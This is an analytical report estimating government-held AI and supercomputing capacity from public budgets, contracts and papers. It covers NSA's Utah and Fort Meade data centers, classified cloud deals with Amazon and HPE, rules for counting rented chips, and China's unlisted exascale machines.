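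NSA planned a High Performance Computing Center with 60 megawatts of technical load at its Fort Meade headquarters. Its price fell with each budget, from $896.5 million in the first request, according to Engadget's *NSA wants $896.5 million to build new supercomputing complex*, to $860.6 million in February 2012 and $792.2 million in the Department of Defense's *Military Construction Defense Wide* (2013). The 2013 document also moved completion up from December 2015 to January 2015. AFCEA's *Fort Meade to Build New High-performance Computing Center* values the construction contract at $564.7 million and gives a later estimated completion date of September 2015.

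The 2013 budget also renamed the project "High Performance Computing Center 2". NSA presumably counted an earlier building as the first, but neither budget identifies it.

These budgets pay for very few computers. For Fort Meade, NSA expected only $40 million from other accounts for furniture, IT and security equipment. Titan, the $94 million supercomputer in Adrian and colleagues' cost estimates, drew about 8 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, computers drawing 60 megawatts would have cost around $700 million. NSA must therefore have paid for most of its machines out of the classified budget.

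The NSA's Utah data center cost $23.5 million per megawatt, and its Fort Meade data center cost $13.2 million. More than half of the difference in total cost is in the electrical systems, which in Utah include a dedicated substation for each critical backup power supply. One likely reason is that Utah stores data that analysts need at any hour, whereas a codebreaking machine can restart a calculation after a power cut. An estimate of an NSA data center's power capacity based only on its price could be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

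| | Utah Data Center | Fort Meade, Center 2 | Oak Ridge, Building 5300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computers | 65 megawatts (official) | 60 megawatts (official) | Not public |
| Cost | $1,529.5 million (official) | $792.2 million (official) | $41 million (Wired) |
| Completion | Planned for December 2013 (official) | Planned for January 2015 (official) or September 2015 (contract) | 2006 (Wired) |
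| Computer floor | 100,000 square feet (Army Corps of Engineers) | About 70,000 square feet (engineering contractor) | Not public |

The floor area for Fort Meade comes from Timmons Group, a civil engineering firm that worked on the project. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a web page by Kiewit, one of the builders, puts the whole complex at about 570,000 square feet, so about an eighth of it is for computers.

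Building 5300, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is much harder to size because the evidence is almost entirely journalism. Bisbal (2015), in *China aims for 100 PF*, a message to a supercomputing mailing list, quotes Wired's 2012 description of an NSA machine there. The Wired article, which relied on a former senior intelligence official, described the machine as probably similar to Jaguar, the laboratory's unclassified supercomputer, but faster and modified for codebreaking. Jaguar drew about 7 megawatts. If the NSA machine drew the same, it used roughly a tenth of the Utah facility's rated power.

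The location is better supported than the size. The leaked NSA documents on decrypting VPN traffic, which became public more than two years after Wired's article, also place high-performance computers at Oak Ridge.

A smaller site, NSA's facility at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado, also appears in the 2012 budget. NSA expected the site to run out of power in fiscal year 2015, so it requested $30 million for a building with up to five 2.5-megawatt generators, for a total of up to 12.5 megawatts. That power would serve the whole site, including its computers.

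Budgets for more recent construction reveal less about computing power. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Military Construction Project Data* (2025) lists an NSA request of $981.6 million. This includes $455 million for a building on the East Campus at Fort Meade and $26.6 million to widen a road, which leaves about $500 million for a cryptologic center in Texas. None of the three project titles includes "computing center". At the costs per megawatt of Utah and Fort Meade, $500 million would pay for 21 to 38 megawatts if the Texas building contained only computers, but it probably also contains many offices.

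### How the estimates for Utah diverged

Before the Utah site opened, the public argument was about how much data it could hold. Reason's *NSA May Be Spending a Mint on a Data Storage Facility* traces the estimate of "yottabytes" to Wired and the estimate of five zettabytes to NPR. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, and a yottabyte is a thousand zettabytes.

NPR's figure came from William Binney, a former NSA technical director turned whistleblower. In the version of the story that Michigan Public (2013) carried, Binney thought five zettabytes could hold about 100 years of the world's communications and still leave room for computers to break codes. An NSA spokeswoman said only that the actual capacity was classified.

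The estimates fell sharply in July 2013, when Forbes obtained blueprints of the site and showed them to Brewster Kahle, the engineer who founded the Internet Archive. KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show* reports his calculation that about 100,000 square feet of server space could hold 10,000 racks of 1.2 petabytes (1,200 terabytes) each, or 12 exabytes in total. That is less than 1/400 of Binney's figure, though Kahle also calculated that a year of American phone calls would fill only about 200 of the racks.

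Lux Ex Umbra's *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a blog post, estimated storage from the site's electricity supply instead. It used Kahle's estimate that cloud storage of the time needed about 4.2 megawatts per exabyte. At that rate, the site could hold about 7.2 exabytes at first and perhaps 15 at full power. The agreement with the blueprint estimate is encouraging, though Kahle supplied the key number for both.

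The same ratio rules out the larger claims. Five zettabytes would have needed 21,000 megawatts, more than 300 times the site's rating, and one yottabyte would have needed more electricity than the world was generating. Magnetic tape uses much less power than disks, but Binney's estimate would still be too high, because each of the 10,000 racks would have had to hold 500 petabytes, equal to 125,000 of the 4-terabyte drives of 2013.

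Some of the early exaggeration may have come from mistaking a forecast of how much data the military might want to store for an estimate of what one building could hold. Deseret News had drawn on a 2008 report about data storage needs that the MITRE Corporation prepared for the Defense Department.

Floor area also misled people. Data Center Knowledge's *More on the NSA Utah Data Center* used information from the Army Corps of Engineers to show that only 100,000 of the site's million square feet would be raised floor for computers. The headline of Sternstein (2013), *The NSA's New Spy Facilities are 7 Times Bigger Than the Pentagon*, is correct only for land area. Utah's plot is 200 acres, about seven times the roughly 29 acres the Pentagon stands on, but by floor area Utah is about a sixth the size of the Pentagon.

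Water is a trace that outsiders can sometimes check with a local supplier, but it gives too high an answer here. WYSU (2013), another station that carried the NPR story, reported that the site needed 1.5 million gallons of cooling water a day. Evaporating a gallon of water absorbs about 9 megajoules of heat, so if all the water evaporated it would carry away

1.5 million × 9 megajoules / 86,400 seconds ≈ 156 megawatts

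which is well over twice the power of the computers. Cooling towers drain off part of their water to stop minerals building up, and the figure may be a maximum for the hottest days.

Wired's graphic has an even larger mismatch. It lists 60,000 tons of cooling equipment, and each ton of cooling capacity removes about 3.5 kilowatts of heat, for a total of 210 megawatts. Spare equipment may explain some of the excess, but an analyst who had only the cooling figure would have overestimated the site's power by a factor of three. The official electrical rating is by far the best starting point.

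### From megawatts to chips

To convert power into AI hardware, divide the power of the site by the power each chip needs, including its share of everything around it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the total draw of an AI data center at roughly twice that of its chips, because the servers, the network and the cooling also use electricity. The number of chips is then

*N* = *P* / (2 × *p*)

where *P* is the site's power and *p* is the maximum sustained power of one chip. At 700 watts per H100, 65 megawatts would run 65,000,000 / 1,400, or about 46,000 of them.

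The factor of 2 is slightly too high for Utah because it includes cooling, which the official 65 megawatts does not. Epoch AI's factor of 1.82, which covers only the server and network, gives 51,000. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, so the figures below still use 2.

In 2026, American agencies were trying to get Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines an ordinary processor with AI chips. Each AI chip draws about 1,200 watts and has about 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed. The Utah data center could power only 27,000 of these AI chips, but they would match the peak 8-bit speed of 68,000 H100s.

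| Site | Power for computers | H100s it could run | Blackwell chips it could run | The Blackwells in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 65 megawatts | 46,000 | 27,000 | 68,000 |
| Fort Meade, Center 2 | 60 megawatts | 43,000 | 25,000 | 62,000 |
| Both | 125 megawatts | 89,000 | 52,000 | 130,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | 676,000 | 394,000 | 985,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the IT power of xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation in September 2026, at 946 megawatts. The combined technical load of the two NSA sites, a nearly equivalent measure, is 13 percent of that. When NSA designed the sites, 60 megawatts was a lot of power for a computing center. Engadget compared it to one of Microsoft's largest data centers.

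The NSA rows are upper limits, and the real numbers of AI chips are probably far lower. NSA designed both sites before large language models existed, and any power used for storage, ordinary servers or codebreaking chips is unavailable for AI. If a tenth of the Utah site's power went to AI chips, the site would have about 4,600 H100s or 2,700 Blackwells.

The layout is a further obstacle. Spread over Kahle's 10,000 racks, Utah's power comes to 6.5 kilowatts per rack. The 72 Blackwell chips in an Nvidia rack draw 86 kilowatts by themselves, about 13 times as much. NSA did leave some room to adapt by specifying chilled water for water-cooled machines at both sites, and floors in Utah that can carry 1,200 pounds per square foot, twice as much as at Fort Meade. A refit is possible, but the agency would have had to replace much of the wiring and plumbing inside the halls.

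The ceilings also date from the original designs. If NSA has brought in more electricity since then, they are too low. They don't cover Oak Ridge, the older machines at Fort Meade or any site that outsiders haven't identified, so 130,000 H100-equivalents is not an upper limit for the agency as a whole. (Searching for unknown sites from satellite images or electricity use is a separate problem.)

### What an intelligence budget could buy

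The intelligence budget limits what agencies can spend on all their sites combined, including those the public doesn't know about. The US government publishes two intelligence budget totals each year. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program and $33.6 billion for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports the armed forces. The government does not publish each agency's share.

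The only detailed public breakdown of the US intelligence budget in recent decades is the request for fiscal year 2013, which Snowden leaked and the Washington Post reported on in August 2013. The request totaled $52.6 billion, including $10.8 billion for the cryptologic program that includes NSA. Adrian and colleagues identified two items in that program that had each grown by more than $100 million. The request included $247 million for "Cryptanalytic IT Systems" and $360 million for an unexplained item called "PEO Program C".

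Those shares allow a rough estimate for 2026. If the cryptologic program still gets 21 percent of the National Intelligence Program, it has about $17 billion a year. Codebreaking IT was 2.3 percent of the cryptologic program in 2013, and the same share would now be about $385 million. If all of that went to AI chips at the $35,000 per H100 that xAI reportedly paid for Colossus, it would buy 11,000 H100-equivalents a year. Adding a sum in proportion to Program C raises the total to about $945 million, or 27,000 H100-equivalents.

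AI has probably changed the agency's priorities, but those two cases assume it hasn't. If AI hardware received a quarter of the cryptologic budget, about $4.2 billion, the agency could buy 120,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the original Colossus had. The share could hardly be much higher, because the same budget has to pay for tens of thousands of staff, collection equipment and the rest of the program. Chips have become cheaper for their speed since 2024, so all three cases may understate what the money would buy now.

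The companies building AI data centers spend far more than intelligence agencies do. In February 2026, Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, nearly two and a half times the budget of the entire National Intelligence Program. No intelligence agency could secretly buy a stock of AI chips comparable to Amazon's with its ordinary budget.

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the spy agencies (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). Congress still had to approve the request. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner.

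If all $9 billion went to hardware at the Colossus price, it would buy about 257,000 H100-equivalents. Supplied as Blackwell chips, these would need around 250 megawatts, twice the combined rating of Utah and Fort Meade. The agencies could not fit them into the two known sites even if they emptied both, so they would need new buildings or space in someone else's. The $800 million would buy about 23,000 H100-equivalents, which would be easier to house because they need only 22 megawatts.

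The real number of chips would be smaller, because part of the $9 billion is for the power supplies and liquid cooling that Grace Blackwell requires. The officials quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said that even with the funding, the cloud companies would face a significant delay in building suitable classified data centers, and that they can't quickly convert commercial ones.

The story is also some of the best evidence about how much AI hardware the agencies already had, because it mostly describes a shortage. The officials said the agencies had not set aside enough money in past years for facilities to house the newest chips. As a result, the CIA, NSA and others could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified cloud networks. A White House official let NSA keep using an Anthropic model partly because it could run on the previous generation of chips.

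An agency with tens of thousands of idle Blackwell chips in a secret building would have had little reason to put up with this shortage. The officials were anonymous and their agencies wanted money, so they may have exaggerated the problem. The shortage was also of AI chips on classified clouds, which a large codebreaking machine would not have relieved. Still, the account makes a big hidden stock of the newest AI chips unlikely as of May 2026, though it doesn't rule out a substantial number of older ones.

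### The cost of testing AI models

In September 2026 the Washington Sun reported that the NSA was spending billions of dollars that year on testing AI models, with computing as the largest cost. If that is right, the agency's spending on AI computing is well above any estimate based on the 2013 proportions.

The report fits with the agency's new duties. NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part, so outsiders can't check the cost by counting the models. The spending may also overlap with the $9 billion request, which was partly meant to speed up testing, so adding the two could count the same chips twice.

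NSA could spend billions on computing without buying machines, by renting chips from a cloud company or paying a developer to run the model on the developer's hardware. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, one H100 costs about $22,000 a year, so $1 billion would rent 46,000 of them for a year. The same money would buy about 29,000 at the Colossus price, and NSA would still own them when the tests ended.

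If NSA pays by the hour for time on a shared cluster, without reserving any chips, the spending adds nothing to state-held compute even under the broader definition.

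## Commercial clouds cleared for secret work

American intelligence agencies have rented computing power from commercial cloud companies since 2013, when the CIA hired Amazon. Renting doesn't require the kind of construction request that revealed the power ratings of the Utah and Fort Meade facilities. But it does leave a public record of contract values, press releases and, when a losing bidder objects, GAO rulings.

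### From owning to renting

The CIA's contract, called C2S, required Amazon to install a copy of its public cloud on government premises and run it there, according to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling on IBM's challenge to the award. The contract had a ceiling of $600 million for its first four years. The CIA calculated a price of $148 million for Amazon's bid and $94 million for IBM's, but chose Amazon because it judged the technology better and the risk lower.

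The CIA wanted a cloud that would automatically give a program more computers when demand rose and take them back when it fell. An agency that owns its machines has to buy enough for its busiest day. Under C2S, the cloud company had to keep spare machines ready instead.

In November 2020 the CIA awarded C2E, a larger successor contract covering all 17 intelligence agencies. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) names the winners as Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, which would compete for individual orders over 15 years. Earlier procurement documents valued the contract at "tens of billions" of dollars, but the CIA never disclosed a ceiling. According to C4ISRNET's *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors* (2020), the agency would not confirm the winners' names.

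NSA had built its own cloud, the IC GovCloud, and opened it to the other agencies. In 2022 Ryan Agee, a technical director at NSA, described a plan to move all of it to two commercial suppliers, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Amazon, according to GovCon Wire. HPE would help NSA "get out of the data center business".

*Hewlett Packard Enterprise wins $2B GreenLake contract with the National Security Agency* (2021) describes the first deal, under which HPE would receive $2 billion over ten years to build and manage computers for NSA in a data center run by QTS, a hosting company, starting in 2022. HPE had bought Cray, NSA's old supplier, in 2019, but it planned to use its Apollo systems and ProLiant servers, which it said suited deep learning and processing large volumes of data. NSA may therefore have kept its codebreaking machines out of the contract.

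Amazon's contract with NSA is worth up to $10 billion. NSA chose the company in 2021, Microsoft protested, and GAO ruled in Microsoft's favor that October. NSA then compared the bids again and still chose Amazon, as Washington Technology's *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon* (2022) reports.

The new system went live in 2024, according to Federal News Network's *NSA goes live with ‘Hybrid Compute Initiative’*. Jennifer Kron, NSA's chief financial manager, said the agency now chose among commercial clouds, its own instance of a top-secret cloud, rented hardware "for things that don't quite work on commercial cloud", and the machines it still had on its own premises.

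### Inside a classified region

A cloud region is a group of data centers that a company runs as one unit. In a classified region, the company normally owns the chips and is responsible for the servers, storage and network, while the agency controls its data and programs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says its Top Secret cloud is physically separate from its other networks and that American citizens with security clearances support it around the clock.

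Amazon opened its first cloud region for top-secret data, Top Secret-East, in northern Virginia in 2014. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) reports the opening of Top Secret-West, whose location Amazon gave only as more than 1,000 miles from the first. Both are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet.

Public cloud customers with different busy periods can share the same spare chips. Because a classified region is separate, agencies can't draw on those chips during a crisis, so the company has to install spare capacity in the region in advance. The region may therefore have many more chips than agencies are using at any moment.

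The capacity a customer reserves depends on the contract, and this was a central issue in the NSA dispute. GAO's *Microsoft Corporation* (2021) shows that Amazon offered to build top-secret regions for NSA alone, while Microsoft offered data centers that NSA would share with other intelligence agencies. NSA's evaluators complained that Microsoft had not separated NSA's own capacity from the shared capacity. So even the customer may not know how much computing power it has in a shared region.

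GAO agreed that NSA could prefer a dedicated region, but it upheld Microsoft's protest for other reasons, including NSA's mistaken belief that another government agency would have to approve each new service Microsoft added to the top-secret cloud.

The ruling also reveals some of the work NSA had in mind. Each bidder had to run an NSA program called BFS Benchmark on its commercial cloud. BFS stands for breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point, as when an analyst traces a suspect's telephone contacts and then their contacts. The bidders had to finish one of the four tests, BFS 36, within 161 minutes. If the 36 means the same as in Graph500, a public ranking of computers by graph-search speed, the test graph had 2^36 (about 69 billion) points. Both Amazon and Microsoft passed.

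NSA also required the data centers to be close to its own sites, but it had the permitted distances blacked out as classified. The released text gives the speed of light in optical fiber as about 124 miles per millisecond, so each millisecond allowed for a signal's round trip adds at most 62 miles to the permitted distance. An outsider who learned the time limit could draw a circle on a map around an NSA site and look for large new buildings inside it.

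### What the contract values show

Most of these contracts have no fixed quantity. NSA orders services as it needs them, up to the $10 billion ceiling, and guaranteed Amazon only $1 million during the first five years. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, the full $10 billion, spread over ten years, would rent about 46,000 chips continuously. The guaranteed $1 million would rent nine for five years. Much of the money will go to storage, ordinary servers and software, so neither number is an estimate of how many chips NSA rents.

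HPE's $2 billion contract gives a tighter limit. At the Colossus price, that money would buy about 57,000 H100-equivalents over ten years. The real number must be far lower, because the money also pays for ordinary servers, staff and data center space.

In June 2026 Amazon offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 if they moved work onto its cloud. The credits are a discount and add no capacity by themselves. But the offer suggests that agencies still run work on their own machines, because Amazon explained it by noting that "many workloads have yet to migrate". Amazon had a motive to stress the remaining work because it was selling the service, but its account fits with Kron's.

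### How much is built

Amazon announced by far the largest plan in November 2025. It would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, or about $38 million per megawatt. H100s alone would cost about $25 million per megawatt at the Colossus price, so the budget probably covers computers as well as buildings.

By the formula used for Utah and Fort Meade, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 540,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to 1.35 million H100s. This is ten times the limit for the two NSA sites combined, though Amazon also plans to use its own Trainium chips, which would need a different conversion.

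Amazon is dividing the 1.3 gigawatts among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions but has not said how much each will get. GovCloud handles sensitive but unclassified work, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*, and AWS says its users include energy, public health and financial services. Access to GovCloud is restricted, but counting all 1.3 gigawatts as secret would overstate the capacity for classified work.

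In August 2026, Amazon gave a figure for classified capacity alone, saying that it and Nvidia plan to install 100,000 GPUs for government work at Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's standard for clouds that hold information classified up to secret. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) describes the project as part of a wider plan to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs to Amazon's cloud in 2027 and 2028.

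If the 100,000 GPUs match current Blackwell chips, they will provide as much computing power as about 250,000 H100s and need 240 megawatts, or 18 percent of the 1.3 gigawatts. Newer chips would be faster but draw more power. Amazon did not say whether the 1.3 gigawatts includes these GPUs, so adding them to an estimate based on that figure could count them twice.

The spy agencies' $9 billion request for AI chips carries a similar risk, because the agencies could spend the money renting these same GPUs.

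Amazon said it would break ground on the $50 billion project in 2026 but, according to MeriTalk, gave no locations or detailed construction schedule. In its June 2026 offer to the agencies, Amazon mentioned the project only as something it had announced the previous fall. None of the 1.3 gigawatts should count as operating capacity until there is evidence of a finished site.

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI companies, has a less definite plan with the defense contractor Leidos. CoreWeave (2026) announced in July that the two would offer AI computing inside data centers accredited for intelligence work. The announcement gives no price or capacity, and the amount of hardware will depend on agencies' needs and congressional funding. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, considers clearance a bigger obstacle than the supply of chips. That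 agrees with the officials who said in May that cloud companies could not quickly convert commercial data centers for secret work.

One new classified cloud began operating in 2026. On June 30, NNSA (2026), the nuclear-weapons agency that owns El Capitan, announced that it had set up a cloud with Amazon for secret nuclear-weapons data. Unlike the agency's own supercomputers, capacity it rents this way would not appear in the TOP500, so even the best-documented part of the government's secret computing is becoming harder to count.

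| Arrangement | Amount | Capacity made public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and Amazon, C2S (2013) | Up to $600 million in the first four years | None | First Top Secret region opened in 2014 |
| Intelligence agencies and five companies, C2E (2020) | "Tens of billions" of dollars | None | In use by 2024 |
| NSA and HPE (2021) | $2 billion over ten years | None | Planned start in 2022 |
| NSA and Amazon (2021, awarded again in 2022) | Up to $10 billion | None | Live in 2024 |
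| Amazon's government expansion (2025) | Up to $50 billion | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts, partly unclassified | Announced |
| CoreWeave and Leidos (July 2026) | Not given | None | Announced |
| Amazon and Nvidia (August 2026) | Not given | 100,000 GPUs, all for classified work | Announced |

Amazon has given capacity figures only for data centers it hasn't built yet. The contracts already in use come with only dollar amounts, so the total capacity of the operating regions can't be calculated from these sources.

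### Britain and Australia

In 2021, the Financial Times revealed that Britain's intelligence agencies had made a similar deal with Amazon. Data Center Dynamics' *UK spy agencies to use Amazon Web Services* gives estimates of £500 million to £1 billion over ten years and identifies GCHQ as the main user. At the upper estimate, the agencies would spend about £100 million a year, enough to rent roughly 6,000 H100s if they bought nothing else.

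The Irish Times' *Amazon strikes deal with UK spy agencies to host top-secret material* cites people familiar with the deal who say that the data stays in Britain and Amazon can't read it. Planned uses included searching across the agencies' databases and picking out particular voices in hours of intercepted recordings. Neither report gives the number of computers.

In July 2024 the Australian government announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion over ten years on a top-secret cloud, which a local Amazon subsidiary would build and run. The government expected it to be in use by 2027, so for now it too counts as announced capacity.

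### Who gets the credit for a rented chip

Epoch AI credits rented chips to their owner, so a chip in one of Amazon's secret regions counts as Amazon's and is missing from a list of government machines. Combining the two counts leads to errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and a cloud company owns 2 million, including 50,000 in a secret region that one of the government's agencies has reserved. The true total is 2.1 million. The table shows how different reporting rules would count this computing power, treating the company's other customers as part of the company.

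| Rule | Government | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report what they own | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Both report what they use or have reserved | 150,000 | 1,950,000 | 2,100,000 |
| The government reports what it uses, the company what it owns | 150,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,150,000 |
| The government reports what it owns, and the company leaves out the secret region | 100,000 | 1,950,000 | 2,050,000 |

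Both parties declare the 50,000 chips in the third row, and neither does in the last. The last case could easily happen if the company's contract forbids it from discussing the region.

Counting by owner is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector can compare a company's declaration with chip sales. But it misses a third of the computing power this government can use. It also makes trends misleading, because state-owned computing power falls when an agency moves its work to Amazon and scraps its old machines, even though the agency can do as much as before. Amazon encourages such moves with $1 billion in credits.

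Counting computers by operator would give the same result in this example, since the company runs the chips it owns, but it would produce odd results elsewhere. El Capitan would no longer count as the government's, because a contractor manages Lawrence Livermore for the Energy Department. NSA's system from HPE would count as HPE's, and an inventory based on buildings would credit it to QTS.

Counting computing power by user comes closest to measuring what a state can do, but it needs a rule for shared cloud regions. The data centers Microsoft offered NSA would have been reserved for the American government but not for any single agency, so an agency-by-agency inventory could omit all of that capacity, while a national one would include it. Some classified capacity isn't the government's under any rule, because Amazon now rents isolated parts of its Secret cloud to defense contractors for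 their own classified work. Northrop Grumman is the first contractor to use it.

Counting only the hours that agencies buy would solve the problem of sharing but would leave out the idle chips that a classified region holds for emergencies. A better inventory would record the owner, operator and user of each cluster separately. Governments would probably resist naming the user, whose identity is often the secret they most want to protect.

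The counting rule also determines which country's total includes chips that are owned in one country and located or used in another. GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, uses chips in Britain that it rents from Amazon, an American company. Amazon now markets what it calls AI Factories to governments worldwide, for work at every level of classification. It also plans to install up to 150,000 AI chips in Saudi Arabia, with its own infrastructure inside a data center built for HUMAIN, a Saudi company. If the United States counted such chips by owner and the host country counted them by location, both national totals would include the same chips.

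## Scientific papers and sanctions notices about China's unlisted machines

For at least five years before June 2026, China kept its fastest computers off the TOP500, but outsiders worked out roughly how powerful some of them were. Chinese scientists published papers about research run on the machines, and US export officials named the organizations that built them. These sources make China the best-documented case of a state withholding large computers from a public ranking.

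### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

A Chinese machine first led the TOP500 in 2010, and another, Sunway TaihuLight, still led it in 2017. Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) puts the last Linpack submission in 2019, and supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026) gives 2016. The largest machines most likely stopped appearing on the list years before the smaller ones did.

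China had made its plans public, so outsiders knew what to look for and when. In 2018 state media reported three prototypes of exascale computers, which reach at least one exaflop/s. Flanders-China's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* lists them as Sunway OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and a machine by the company Sugon. The director of one national supercomputing center expected the full Sunway system between mid-2020 and mid-2021, according to TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*.

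In October 2021 The Next Platform, citing an anonymous source, reported that OceanLight and Tianhe-3 were both running. According to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*, that report gave each machine's speed as about 1.3 exaflop/s at peak and 1.05 sustained. The article adds that David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, presented more details at a conference that November, and that some of them matched peer-reviewed papers.

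The strongest of those papers, *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), describes a simulation of a quantum computer that ran on 107,520 of OceanLight's processors, with 41.9 million cores. The simulation sustained 1.2 exaflop/s with 32-bit numbers and 4.4 exaflop/s with a mixture of 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Both speeds are conservative, because they include only the arithmetic that the calculation needed, and the processors' own counters gave totals 10 to 20 percent higher.

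The paper also allows an estimate of the machine's peak speed at 64 bits, the precision that Linpack uses. Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, collects figures of about 14 teraflop/s for each processor, so the total is

107,520 × 14 teraflop/s ≈ 1.5 exaflop/s

This is a minimum, because Liu and colleagues describe 107,520 processors as their largest experiment and not as the whole machine.

Estimating a Linpack score from the peak also requires assuming what share of the peak the machine reaches. The Next Platform later put OceanLight at about 1.22 exaflop/s on Linpack, or 81 percent of its peak, the same share as in the anonymous source's figures. Its predecessor, TaihuLight, reached only 74 percent. At that rate OceanLight would reach 1.1 exaflop/s, so the estimate could easily be off by 10 percent.

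The evidence for Tianhe-3's performance is much weaker. The Next Platform later gave estimates it described as rumored, 2.05 exaflop/s at peak and 1.57 on Linpack, for Xingyi, a machine usually taken to be Tianhe-3. That peak is 58 percent higher than the one in the 2021 report. The location is also uncertain, since The Next Platform places Xingyi at the national center in Guangzhou, while Flanders-China attributes Tianhe-3 to the one in Tianjin. The first report may have been wrong, the machine may have been expanded, or the two sets of figures may be for different computers.

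Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, said after attending a workshop in Beijing in 2023 that China might already have three exascale computers running, more than any other country (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). His Chinese colleagues seemed "quite proud" of them, but he said that the general idea of their design and capability came from published research. His opinion, though well informed, therefore adds little independent evidence about their speed.

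Dongarra also told Ling that the Chinese "have not run the benchmarks". This contradicts the anonymous source in *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, who said that both machines ran Linpack in March 2021. Dongarra later told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese "just have not submitted the results" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*), which fits the source's account better.

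China's own ranking is also incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* reports that the 2023 edition left out the exascale machines. According to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025), an unnamed system rated at 620 petaflop/s led the next edition. China listed this system, which would have ranked fifth on the TOP500 at the time, without publicly identifying its owner.

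### What the sanctions notices add

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. The department gives its reasons in the notices that add names to the list, so these notices are one of the few official sources on who builds China's supercomputers and for whom.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) names Sugon, the National University of Defense Technology and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the leaders of China's exascale work. According to the notice, Sugon had publicly acknowledged various military customers. The Commerce Department had added the university to the Entity List in 2015 for putting American chips into supercomputers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation", and the university had since bought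 more using another name and four other addresses.

A second notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), took effect on April 8, 2021, a month after the reported Linpack runs. It added seven organizations, including the national supercomputing centers in Wuxi and Shenzhen and the chip designers Sunway Microelectronics and Phytium. The stated grounds are much vaguer than in 2019. The notice lists all seven for activities supporting China's military actors, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs, without specifying which center did what. *U.S. adds Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist* (Shepardson, 2021) reports that the department was a little more specific with the press, saying the seven were involved with "building supercomputers used by China's military actors".

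These notices are weaker evidence than their official tone suggests. To list an organization, an interdepartmental committee needs only a majority vote and "reasonable cause to believe" that the organization is acting, or might act, against American interests. The notices don't include the underlying evidence or the speed of any machine.

They also aren't fully independent of the TOP500. At a conference in Hamburg in June 2026, James Lin, vice director of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's supercomputing center, showed a slide matching Chinese entries on the TOP500 with Chinese names on the Entity List. Lockwood, who was there, concluded that the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a "hitlist". If American officials chose their targets partly from the TOP500, the sanctions are poor evidence about machines that never appeared on it.

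Fear of sanctions is the usual explanation for China's withdrawal, and the timing in 2021 supports it. But it can't be the whole reason, because China submitted TaihuLight in 2016, a year after the first sanctions on the defense university.

Analysts of the Chinese military have also connected the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute, which developed the Sunway computers, with China's signals-intelligence service. They place its parent, the 56th Research Institute, under the Third Department, the part of the army's General Staff that intercepted communications. The 2019 US notice confirms that the 56th Research Institute of the General Staff owns the Wuxi institute, and says the Wuxi institute's mission is to support military modernization. (The description was out of date, because the army had abolished the General Staff in 2016.) The notice doesn't mention the Third Department or signals intelligence,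 which leaves the intelligence link plausible but unconfirmed.

Even a confirmed link between OceanLight's developer and the military would be weak evidence of how the machine is used. IBM built HARVEST for NSA while selling ordinary computers to other customers. Liu and colleagues worked at civilian institutions and used nearly 42 million of OceanLight's cores for their quantum simulation. A military developer would more likely give codebreakers a separate machine than have them share one with visiting scientists.

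### LineShine

LineShine, at the national center in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026 with a Linpack speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, 80 percent of its peak. Its operators had unveiled it that April, and Lockwood dates its start to the end of 2025, so it was unlisted for only months.

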